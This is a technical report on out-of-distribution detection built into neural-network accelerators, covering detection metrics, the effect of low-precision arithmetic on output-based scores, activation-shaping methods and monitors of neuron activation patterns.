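# Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural-Network Hardware

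## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why build it into an accelerator?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a neural network is in use, that an input differs from the network's training data. The input may show something absent from that data, or something familiar under unfamiliar conditions. Most networks return an answer in either case, often with no sign that anything is wrong. A detector flags these inputs so that the surrounding system can discard the prediction, hand control to a person or enter a safe state. Detection usually runs as software, but engineers have also begun to build detection circuits into accelerators, the hardware specialised for running neural networks.

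Without out-of-distribution detection, a network can confidently label an object that belongs to none of its categories. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested a sign reader that runs on a small computer inside a car and sorts traffic signs into 41 categories. In a video of unusual signs, the network labelled a large decorative blue board with white text "direction" with 89% confidence, although the board was not a traffic sign. To stop labels flickering between frames, the software locks a label that appears in three of the last five readings with average confidence above 60%, so the wrong label would have stayed in place as the car drove by. The system correctly marked another unfamiliar board "unknown", but its classifications were right only 37% of the time over the whole video, compared with 75% in dense city traffic.

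MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a network that uses 52 sensor channels to identify any fault in a simulated chemical plant. The network was trained on normal operation and 17 kinds of fault, which it classifies with 99.9% accuracy. When tested on three kinds of fault missing from its training data, it labelled every run "fault-free".

Both failures have the same cause. The last layer of a classifier produces logits, one raw score per class, and a standard step turns them into probabilities that add up to 1 over the classes in the training set. No probability is assigned to "none of these" unless the designers make it a class. A high probability therefore means only that one class outscored the others. Researchers have known about the problem for a decade. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution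 Samples* (2017) cites earlier work in which handwritten-digit classifiers gave random noise 91% confidence.

### What counts as out of distribution

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, formally defines OOD relative to a reference distribution of inputs and their labels. A second distribution is OOD if, for every share δ between 0 and 1, some region holds more than δ of the second distribution's probability while the reference distribution's probability there is smaller than any positive number. So practically all the new data fall where the training data never do. For example, photographs of cars are OOD for a set of labelled animals. The definition is stricter than practice because it compares whole distributions and requires a clean break between them, whereas a detector sees one input at a time and conditions can change gradually, as when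 fog thickens.

Data can differ from the training set in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates with driving. In a semantic shift, the system encounters an object from a category it doesn't have, such as a bicycle. In a covariate shift, objects from familiar categories look different, as they do at night.

Researchers disagree about whether a covariate shift alone makes an input OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still recognise the dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule. Hardware researchers tend to use a wider meaning that includes such shifts. *Towards Functional Safety of Neural Network Hardware Accelerators* (Meyers, Hefenbrock and colleagues, 2025) counts handwritten digits with added stripes or inverted colours as OOD. *Design Methodology for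 Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) does the same for road images with artificial rain, snow or altered light. The rest of this report uses the wider meaning because it suits a device in the field, where the lens gets dirty and the weather changes. However, a detector that follows it will flag some inputs that the network would have classified correctly.

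"Near-OOD" is also used in two ways. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD images show new content in a familiar style, while far-OOD images also change the style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and pictures of house numbers are far-OOD. Meyers and colleagues apply "near-OOD" to their corrupted digits, whose content is unchanged. Both uses describe OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data, so here the term covers any such input. These are usually the hardest OOD inputs to detect.

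### From a score to a flag

The detector computes an OOD score S(x) for the input x and raises the flag if the score is at least a threshold λ. Some methods give familiar inputs high scores, so they reverse the comparison.

Designers usually set the threshold using only in-distribution data, since nobody can predict all the unfamiliar inputs a device will meet. They run the detector on familiar inputs, sort the scores, and place the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags only a tolerable share of those inputs.

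Suppose that 20 in-distribution inputs receive the scores 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40, and that five OOD inputs receive 19, 35, 43, 47 and 51. The detector flags every score above 38. It wrongly flags one in-distribution input, the one at 40, so the false-alarm rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. It also flags three of the five OOD inputs, so the detection rate is 60% and the miss rate is 40%. This threshold accepts exactly 95% of the in-distribution inputs, so the 40% miss rate is also the detector's FPR-95. FPR-95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so a lower value is better.

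The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds, whereas FPR-95 describes only one. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more unusual score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. The example has 5 × 20 = 100 such pairs. The OOD inputs at 43, 47 and 51 each score as more unusual than all 20 in-distribution inputs, the one at 35 scores as more unusual than 17, and the one at 19 more unusual than 9. That makes 86 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.86. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score in-distribution inputs as more unusual than OOD inputs.

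A great deal can hang on where the threshold lies. For the chemical plant, MathWorks uses the network's highest class probability as the score, flags runs that fall below a threshold, and tries three settings:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, chosen by eye | 11.8% | 0% |
| 0.9861, the best separation of the two groups | 7.5% | 0.07% |
| Set to accept 95% of familiar training runs | 5.4% | 30.4% |

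Between the last two rows, the false-alarm rate falls by two percentage points, while misses rise from one run in 1,500 to almost a third of runs. This detector's FPR-95 is mediocre, but a slightly different setting makes it nearly perfect on these faults.

The AUROC can mislead in the opposite direction. In their paper on *TERMon*, a hardware monitor for neural networks, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) measured how well a network's output uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. The AUROC was a respectable 0.836, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, thresholding the uncertainty detected only 2.8% of the house numbers. Some ordinary photographs are hard to classify and leave the network about as uncertain as house numbers do, so a threshold lenient enough to accept nearly all of these photographs also accepts most of the house numbers.

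### Two meanings of "false positive"

Published false-positive figures can be misleading to compare, because researchers have never agreed on which inputs to call positive.

Meyers and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. MathWorks, *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) do the same. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR-95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalies. Zhang and colleagues and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) use the same definition.

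With the 25 scores above, the detector has to catch all five OOD inputs to catch at least 95% of them, so the threshold drops to 19. It then flags 11 of the 20 familiar inputs, which makes FPR-95 55%. The other convention gives 40% on the same scores.

In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) noted that papers cite one another's results while switching between the two definitions of FPR95, and proposed calling them FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD. The works from 2026 still use the single name for both. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) is also inconsistent. It defines the measure as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for normal ones, then describes it as a propensity for "false alarms", which suggests the opposite error.

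Papers on hardware monitors add to the risk of confusion, because engineers who build alarms naturally call a needless alarm a false positive. Sateesan and Dushku report a false-positive rate of 1.03%, the share of normal inputs that their monitor flags. One of the rates Meyers and colleagues report is 31%, the share of clothing images that pass as handwritten digits. Comparing the two rates would be meaningless because they measure different errors.

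From here on, a false alarm is an in-distribution input that is flagged, and a miss is an OOD input that is not, whatever terms the original papers use. FPR-95 always means the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. The AUROC is the same whichever group is treated as "positive", as long as higher scores indicate that group.

### How an accelerator runs a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a set of numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products along with a constant, and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, feed the next layer, and the last layer produces the logits. Most of the work is therefore one operation, multiply and add, repeated a vast number of times. An accelerator is fast because many small circuits perform this operation at once.

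A neural network computes its first-layer activations well before its logits, so a circuit that monitors the early layers can flag an input as out-of-distribution while the main network is still computing. Meyers and colleagues call this concurrent detection.

Networks normally train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. For small devices, designers store the weights and activations in fewer bits, a step called quantisation, which saves memory and energy but loses detail. Eight bits is a common choice, and Meyers and colleagues use only one. In their one-bit digit classifier, some changes in brightness have no effect, because a pixel has to cross a threshold before anything in the network changes. A detector that relies on the network's activity cannot detect these changes, although they don't affect the network's answer either.

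Accelerators also tend to use fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of bits before and after the binary point and need simpler circuits than floating point. When Meyers and colleagues adapted existing detection formulas for hardware, they used ten-bit numbers, with two bits for the whole part and eight for the fraction. These numbers are spaced 1/256 apart and span a range of only 4.

Much of the research on detection circuits uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019) describes their parts. The basic element is the lookup table (LUT), which in a typical modern chip maps up to six input bits to one or two output bits by any rule the designer chooses. A large FPGA can have millions of LUTs, along with registers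 that hold bits between clock ticks, blocks of memory, and ready-made arithmetic units called DSP blocks, which multiply two numbers and add a third. Neural networks on FPGAs usually rely heavily on DSP blocks, and *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) reports that the limited number of these blocks constrains larger designs. *Bottom-Up FPGA Reconfigurable Accelerator Overlay Generation* (2026) notes that memory outside the chip is slower to reach. A detector that needs neither DSP blocks nor memory blocks therefore leaves the scarcest parts for the network.

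Engineers measure the size of an FPGA circuit in lookup tables (LUTs). Because chips differ in size, LUT counts are a better basis for comparison than percentages of a chip. The accelerator that Meyers and colleagues monitor uses 97,508 LUTs, or 42% of its chip. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor uses 3,733, which is 7% of the smaller chip they used and would be less than 2% of the chip Meyers and colleagues used.

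An application-specific chip has its circuits fixed at manufacture, so any detector has to be part of the original design. These chips can also be very small. Eyeriss, a research accelerator used as the baseline in *BARE-AI* (2026), measures 3.5 mm on each side. Compute-in-memory hardware differs even more from ordinary processors because it multiplies and adds inside the memory array that holds the weights, which saves the energy of moving them.

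### The case for a circuit and the case for software

The simplest argument for building detection into hardware is timing. Yuhas and colleagues calculate that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during a check that takes one second, and 2.8 metres during one that takes a tenth of a second. Designers also need to know how long the check could take in the worst case, and software timing varies. On a 55-minute drive, Mishra and colleagues' sign reader took 66 milliseconds to find and track signs, up 79% from 37 milliseconds in the laboratory, and the time to classify each sign rose by 60%. They suspected camera capture, data logging and changes in clock speed, but did not separate the causes. A dedicated circuit takes the same number of clock cycles however busy the processor is. Sateesan and Dushku's decision logic takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed.

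Moving data also takes time. A check on the network's output cannot begin until the network has finished, and if the check runs on a separate processor, the values must be sent there first. Meyers and colleagues avoid much of this transfer by putting the sensors and the detector on the same FPGA as the network.

Building the detector in hardware can also isolate it from other programs. A software detector shares a processor with them, so heavy load can delay it and an intruder who takes over the software can switch it off. Sateesan and Dushku make this a central reason for a hardware monitor, but their prototype delivers only part of the benefit. The board's ordinary processor still runs the network and extracts the eight measurements the monitor uses to make its decision, so a software crash would stop the measurements from arriving. The fixed response time of two cycles starts when the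 measurements arrive, so it does not yet cover the whole path from image to flag.

Software has the advantage while the right method is uncertain, as it is now. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found that none performed best on every data set. A team that builds one method into silicon risks choosing the wrong one, while a software team can switch methods with an update. Software also needs no extra circuitry and allows methods that need more computation. Yuhas and colleagues ran entire second networks as detectors on hobbyist computers. Tuning cut response times by 37.5% in one case and 51.2% in the other, with AUROC losses of 3.5% and 0.7%, respectively. Such tuning can make software much faster on average, but it doesn't guarantee a worst-case response time.

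The two options are also more alike than they sound. Meyers and colleagues keep their thresholds in writable storage, as do Sateesan and Dushku, so an operator can adjust them without changing the circuit. An FPGA can also be reconfigured with a completely new detector. The method itself is fixed only in an application-specific chip. A circuit makes most sense when there is a hard deadline and the designers already trust the score.

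Wherever it runs, a detector needs a signal that differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It can take one from several places:

- The network's output, meaning the logits or the probabilities, which exist only once the last layer has finished.
- Activity inside the network, such as the size of the activations or the number of zeros among them. Sateesan and Dushku combine measurements of this kind with simple statistics of the input image and the output. The on-chip counters in *BARE-AI* gather similar data, though to catch attacks that flip bits in memory.
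- The chip's power draw, which on-chip sensors register as small changes in voltage.
- A separate model beside the main network. *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers* (2025) describes a small one for particle-physics instruments, whose simulated FPGA version gave scores equal to the software's or off by one.
- Repeated random sampling. Becktor and colleagues run a classifier ten times on the same image, each time with about a tenth of its neurons switched off at random, and use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

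## How well do scores from the network's output work in low-precision hardware?

The simplest OOD detectors compute a score from the logits, which the network produces anyway. Low precision can harm these detectors in two ways. Storing the network in fewer bits changes the logits, and fixed-point arithmetic can distort the score. Researchers often measure both effects together, although the effects have different remedies.

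### Four scores from the same logits

An n-class network outputs n logits, z₁ to zₙ. The standard way to turn them into probabilities is softmax, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ), where pᵢ is the probability of class i, exp(z) is e to the power z, and the sum covers all the classes. The table shows four common scores for two sets of logits from a three-class network. One class stands out in the first set, and none does in the second.

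| Score | Formula | (3.0, 1.0, 0.5) | (1.2, 1.0, 0.9) | Expected for OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max pᵢ | 0.821 | 0.391 | Low |
| Maximum logit | max zᵢ | 3.0 | 1.2 | Low |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0.588 | 1.091 | High |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zᵢ) | −3.197 | −2.140 | High |

For the first set, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 24.45. The highest probability is 20.09 / 24.45, or 0.821, and the energy is minus the natural logarithm of 24.45. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With three classes it cannot exceed log 3, or 1.099, and the second set's entropy is close to that.

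The second set is more unusual than the first by all four scores, but the scores do not always agree. Adding 2 to every logit in the second set gives (3.2, 3.0, 2.9). The softmax score and the entropy stay the same because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The maximum logit rises to 3.2 and the energy falls to −4.140, so by these two scores the second set is now more familiar than the first.

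*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the negative energy as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. For n logits zᵢ with maximum m, the negative energy equals m + log Σ exp(zᵢ − m), and the second term lies between 0 and log n. In full precision, the energy score often works better than softmax. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which introduced the energy score, tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against six sets of OOD images. Energy had a lower FPR-95 than softmax on every set, and the average fell from 51% to 33%, but its AUROC was worse on two sets.

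### What each score needs from a circuit

Finding the maximum logit takes only comparisons. A circuit can compare the logits in pairs, then compare the winners, until one remains. For ten classes, this takes nine comparators in four levels, plus one comparison with the threshold.

Softmax also needs exponentials, a sum and a division. *Hardware Implementation of a Softmax-Like Function for Deep Learning* (Kouretas and Paliouras, 2020) uses the same tree of comparators to find the largest logit, m, then subtracts m from every logit and looks up the exponentials in a table. The differences are never positive, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the table small.

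A detector can avoid the division. The highest probability equals 1 / Σ exp(zₖ − m), so flagging probabilities below 0.8 is the same as flagging sums above 1.25. Energy uses the same sum but also requires its logarithm and m. Entropy is the hardest to compute, because the circuit must multiply each probability by its own logarithm.

Some simplifications of softmax keep the predicted class the same but make the top output useless for out-of-distribution detection. The simplest circuit that Kouretas and Paliouras propose leaves out the denominator and outputs exp(zᵢ − m). Since m is the largest logit, the winning class always gets an output of exactly 1. In their tests on the image classifier ResNet-50, the circuit gave 1 both for an image with a top softmax probability of 0.99992 and for one with 0.363.

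Another version of the circuit approximates the probabilities by restoring the largest terms of the sum. For ten classes, in an older 90-nanometre process with a 4-nanosecond time limit, design software estimated an area of 17,293 square micrometres for the smallest circuit, 25,597 for this version and 43,576 for an earlier design by another researcher. The version that provides the information a detector needs is therefore about 48% larger than the smallest circuit, but still much smaller than the earlier design.

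The cheapest circuit may still be usable if the detector applies its threshold to the second-largest output, which still depends on the gap between the top two logits. That output was 0 for the confident image and 0.374 for the doubtful one. In the worked example, it would be 0.135 for the first set and 0.819 for the second.

### The example in ten-bit arithmetic

Suppose the detector uses the ten-bit format of Meyers and colleagues, with two bits before the binary point and eight after it. Without a sign bit, the highest possible number is 3.996, and rounding changes only two logits, 1.2 to 1.199 and 0.9 to 0.898. If one of the two leading bits holds the sign, the highest possible number drops to 1.996, and the logit of 3.0 is clipped to that value. The maximum logit still ranks the two sets correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.8 to 0.8.

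The exponentials cause more trouble because their sums, 24.45 and 8.50, both exceed the range of the unsigned format. If the circuit caps them at 3.996, both energies become −1.385 and the detector cannot tell the two sets apart. If the circuit instead drops the bits that do not fit, the result can be worse, because the exponential of the largest logit changes from 20.09 to 0.09 and the most likely class looks like the least likely.

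Subtracting the largest logit first prevents both failures here. The sums become 1.217 and 2.560, which fit, and give the correct softmax scores of about 0.82 and 0.39. With ten nearly tied classes the sum would approach 10, so the adder needs a few extra bits even with the subtraction.

The range of logits a circuit must handle depends on the network. Kouretas and Paliouras found logits as high as 56 in 1,000 runs of VGG-16, another image classifier, and needed six bits before the binary point.

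Limited precision matters most for probabilities near 0 and 1. With eight fractional bits, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The possible thresholds around 0.99 are 0.984, 0.988 and 0.992, which is coarse for a case like the MathWorks chemical plant, where a shift of less than 0.004 made a clear difference. To compute entropy, the circuit needs a special rule for probabilities below about 0.002, because they round to zero, which has no logarithm.

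### Why ODIN suits inference hardware badly

ODIN improves on the softmax score by changing the input slightly and running the network again. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, describe these steps:

1. Run the network on the image x, divide the logits by a temperature T, and compute the highest softmax probability S.
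2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of log S, which shows how each pixel would have to change to raise S.
3. Move every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction.
4. Run the network on the altered image and use its highest softmax probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

The change tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar images, ODIN cut the FPR-95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from the OOD set, though they report that the choice of tuning set hardly matters.

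ODIN's second step is difficult on an inference accelerator because it needs a gradient. The accelerator computes forwards and can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but computing a gradient requires the circuit to keep information from every layer and pass values back through the weights. Meyers and colleagues left ODIN out of their fixed-point tests for this reason, and noted that running the network a second time would by itself double the delay.

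ODIN's usual settings are also poorly suited to low precision. At a temperature of 1,000, the best in the test above, the two sets of logits in the worked example score 0.33383 and 0.33339, and both round to 85/256 in the ten-bit format. The best ε was 0.0012, which is less than half the gap of 0.0039 between neighbouring eight-bit pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A device that stored the altered image in eight bits on that scale would therefore round the alteration away.

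Omitting ODIN probably makes little difference to detection on very low-precision networks. Meyers and colleagues ran it in floating point on their one-bit networks, where it missed 56% of clothing images shown to the digit classifier, compared with 54% for plain softmax. On the traffic-sign classifier, it was within one percentage point of softmax on every OOD set. A one-bit activation is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient ODIN uses can only be approximate, and the tiny change it makes to the pixels rarely flips an activation.

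In *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*, Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026) use ODIN on small devices to select unfamiliar inputs for experts to label later. They argue that these devices can handle the gradient computation because they usually run small networks. A late score does little harm here, but the doubled delay is a much stronger objection for a detector that has to stop a machine in time.

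### The tests on networks with one to eight bits

Meyers and colleagues tested the output scores as baselines for their own detector, which uses the chip's power draw. They first trained a digit classifier with four layers of 64 neurons at several precisions from one to eight bits, and measured the FPR-95 on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The scores missed more OOD images at lower precision.

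Lower precision may not be the only cause of that trend. A network with fewer bits may also be a worse classifier, and the one-bit version classified only 92.95% of the digits correctly. Without the other versions' accuracies, we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from coarse logits and how much from a weaker network.

Next they kept the networks at one bit and varied the arithmetic used to compute the score, comparing 32-bit floating point with the ten-bit fixed-point format. They used the digit classifier and two larger networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs. They report only calculations that simulate hardware arithmetic, with no circuits for these scores. Each table cell gives the floating-point result, then the fixed-point result.

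| Score | Digits, tested on clothing: FPR-95 | AUROC | CIFAR-10, tested on Tiny ImageNet: FPR-95 | AUROC | Traffic signs, tested on Tiny ImageNet: FPR-95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Softmax probability | 0.54 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
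| Entropy | 0.55 → 0.98 | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.72 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.25 | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.08 |
| Energy | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.28 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.16 |

Low precision barely affects the maximum logit, whose FPR-95 rises by at most two percentage points across all 12 combinations of network and OOD set. Softmax is almost as stable in most cases on the two larger networks, although the share of house numbers it misses on the traffic-sign network rises from 67% to 76%. On the digit classifier, the share of clothing images it misses rises from about half to nearly all. Entropy fails on all three networks.

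### Does low precision destroy these scores?

Meyers and colleagues conclude that fixed-point arithmetic breaks the softmax score on the digit classifier and stops entropy from working properly. Their published AUROC figures suggest something different. The argument below is based on an analysis of those figures, and Meyers and colleagues do not make it.

A score that had lost all its information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. At 0.18, the score puts 82% of the pairs in the wrong order. Reversing the comparison would raise the AUROC to 0.82, close to the 0.85 that the same score achieves in floating point.

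The other OOD sets for the digit classifier show the same pattern. Reversing the fixed-point softmax score gives AUROCs of 0.82 for clothing, 0.69 for corrupted digits, 0.82 for grey photographs and 0.85 for random noise, each exactly 0.03 below the floating-point value. If the original score was reversed by mistake, the ten-bit arithmetic lowers AUROC by 0.03.

The entropy results fit this interpretation even better. On the traffic-sign network, the reversed fixed-point entropy has AUROCs of 0.92, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.91, identical to those of the floating-point softmax score on the same four sets. Here the floating-point entropy looks faulty, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.60.

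What caused the reversal is less clear. There are at least three candidates:

- **A sign convention.** Softmax and the maximum logit should be low for OOD inputs, while entropy and energy should be high. A program that treats them all alike will reverse some of them. This could explain entropy, which is reversed on all three networks. It explains softmax less well, because only the digit classifier is affected, unless that network had separate code.
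- **The softmax approximation.** Meyers and colleagues also considered the design by Kouretas and Paliouras. Its cheapest version cannot by itself explain the softmax result, because a top output that is always 1 would give an AUROC of 0.5, and would do so on all three networks. It can reverse entropy, though. Putting its outputs for the worked example into the entropy formula gives 0.476 for the clear set and 0.386 for the undecided one.
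- **Overflow.** If the exponentials exceed the range and the circuit drops the extra bits, confident inputs can look doubtful. That would depend on how large a network's logits are, so it could affect one network and spare the others.

We can't tell from the published figures which of these is right. We also can't calculate the corrected FPR-95 from them, because it depends on how the scores are spread at the opposite end of the ranking. Rerunning the test with the comparison reversed would answer the question quickly.

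The energy results also have problems, some of which appear before any fixed-point arithmetic. On the CIFAR-10 network, floating-point energy has an AUROC of exactly 0.50 and misses every image in all four OOD sets, as a constant score would. The fixed-point version reaches an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78 once the score is reversed. Fewer bits cannot add information, so the floating-point baseline probably contains a mistake. One possible mistake is computing energy from log-probabilities instead of logits, which would give every input a score of zero because the exponentials always sum to 1.

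On the digit classifier, energy performs poorly in both formats, possibly because the logits are small. Energy differs from the maximum logit by a term that can reach log 10, or 2.3, for ten classes and is largest when the logits are nearly equal. When the logits span only about 4, this term can cancel much of the difference in maximum logit between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Lowering the temperature t, usually 1, in the general formula −t log Σ exp(zᵢ/t) can reduce this effect. In the worked example, lowering t to 0.1 widens the gap between the two energies from 1.06 to 1.78.

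In these tests, output scores are poor on one-bit networks even with accurate arithmetic. The best score still misses 54% of clothing images and 86% of corrupted digits. The tests do not show that low-precision arithmetic destroys output scores.

### Evidence from other quantised networks

Results are better at eight bits. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) quantised ten models that match images with text, using 16 methods and storing weights in eight, six or four bits. In eight-bit models whose accuracy fell by no more than 2%, the average gap between the confidence scores of familiar and unfamiliar images widened from 1.29 to 1.53. They suggest that coarser numbers filter out fine detail that makes a network overconfident. In badly quantised models, the two groups of scores moved closer together and overlapped.

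These results make quantisation look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only the models that stayed accurate after it. When Bouguerra and colleagues quantised models without retraining, accuracy fell by more than 5% in 44% of the evaluations. OOD detection rose and fell with accuracy (correlation 0.994), but changed less than half as much. The researchers also simulated the quantisation on graphics processors and kept the last layer of each model in full precision. That layer produces the values used to compute the scores.

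In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) ran genuine eight-bit networks on an ordinary computer to classify breast scans as malignant or benign. They were looking for errors on familiar kinds of scan, not for OOD inputs. Accuracy on the quarter of scans with the lowest confidence was 15 to 19 percentage points lower than on the rest, so confidence was still informative at eight bits. Comparing each output with the original 32-bit network's widened the difference to 21 to 31 points. However, a device would have to store and run both networks, which defeats the purpose of quantising.

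Storing a network's weights in four bits can increase the need for detection, because the network may become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that a small image classifier's accuracy on sketches, a style absent from its training data, fell from 68.6% to 64.6% after quantisation to four bits. Its accuracy on familiar images stayed about the same, so testing on those alone would have missed the loss. The experiment measured only classification and did not test whether a detector would have flagged the sketches.

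Some related work includes measurements on small devices. *TCUQ* (2025) timed an uncertainty score on two microcontrollers with the chips' own cycle counters, and measured energy from the current on the power rail. Its score also uses consistency over time, and one test checks whether the score detects drops in accuracy in a stream of inputs. *EdgeZSAD* (2026) tested an anomaly detector on three boards with 4,971 images, using eight-bit weights but 16-bit activations. Both methods run as software on existing chips, and neither paper compares the four output scores in fixed-point hardware.

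### Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations

Since 2021, researchers have improved the energy score by adjusting the activations just before the last layer. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the main versions. ReAct caps activations at a fixed value, because OOD inputs tend to produce a few abnormally high ones. ASH removes the low activations and enlarges the rest, while SCALE enlarges all of them.

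The newer Catalyst, by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), uses an earlier set of values. Image networks usually end with many small maps, called channels, and average each one before the last layer. Catalyst takes a statistic from each channel before the averaging, such as its highest value, cuts it to a ceiling c, and adds up the results:

γ = Σ min(fᵢ, c)

Here fᵢ is the statistic for channel i. The method then multiplies the energy score by γ. It can also be combined with ReAct.

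Hassan and colleagues compared these methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the average FPR-95 over four OOD sets, for ResNet-50 and for MobileNet-v2, a network designed for phones and other small devices.

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| ODIN | 56.5% | 54.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 58.9% |
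| ReAct | 30.8% | 48.9% |
| ASH | 22.8% | 38.7% |
| SCALE | 21.9% | 34.3% |
| Catalyst (channel maximum) with ReAct | 17.6% | 29.3% |

Catalyst's gains are large, but smaller on the network most like those an embedded device would run. They also shrink for near-OOD inputs. Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE at separating CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100.

Other studies found that these adjustments can make detection worse. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), ReAct worsened the average result of all nine scores it was applied to, on both types of network. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH falls almost to chance on a vision transformer, a type of network whose activations are spread evenly instead of being mostly zero. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains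 when to expect such failures. Under the assumptions behind SCALE, enlarging activations helps if the ratio of their average to their spread is higher for familiar inputs than for OOD inputs. If the ratio is lower, removing activations works better. A designer can measure this ratio in advance for familiar inputs, but not for the OOD inputs the network will meet later.

None of these comparisons ran on an accelerator, so the hardware requirements are estimates based on the algorithms. ReAct seems to need the least computation, with one comparison per activation. An eight-bit network already clips its activations at a maximum value, and lowering that maximum might achieve much the same effect without extra computation. But if the classification has to stay unchanged, the last layer must run twice, once with the original activations and once with the clipped ones.

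ASH and SCALE need a percentile of the activations for each input, which requires sorting or counting hundreds of values. SCALE then multiplies the activations by at least e (about 2.72), which would push a logit of 3.0 to about 8, well outside the ten-bit range. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) avoids the second run of the last layer by applying a similar factor directly to the logits. Catalyst needs only comparisons, a running sum and one multiplication, but summing over hundreds of channels requires a wide register.

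Most of this is impossible on the one-bit networks that Meyers and colleagues used, because each activation has only two possible values. There are no unusually high activations to clip and no meaningful percentile. A circuit can still count how many neurons are active.

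## Can a circuit check a network's internal activity during inference?

A monitor that reads a network's hidden layers can start before the network has computed its logits, and it has far more values to work with than the logits alone. It compares the activity an input causes with a record of the activity familiar inputs caused. The record must fit on a chip and be quick to check, so it can't hold the activations of every training image. Researchers have tried several ways of condensing it, first in software.

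### Recording which neurons are active

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced the output of each neuron in a late layer to one bit, which is 1 if the output is above zero and 0 if not. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the patterns of all correctly classified images by class. In use, the monitor raises a warning if a new input's pattern isn't in the set for the predicted class. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also allows the cut-off to be the average of the values seen in training.

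Requiring an exact match is too strict because a new image of a familiar kind often switches a neuron or two. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept patterns within a small Hamming distance of a stored one, which is the number of positions where two patterns differ. For example, 10110 and 10010 are at distance 1. On handwritten digits, with 40 monitored neurons, exact matching gave warnings for 7.66% of validation images, and allowing two differences cut this to 0.6%. But the published rates imply that the looser rule also cut the share of the network's errors that triggered a warning, from about 69% to 16%. These tests used only familiar kinds of image, so they don't measure how often the method detects OOD inputs.

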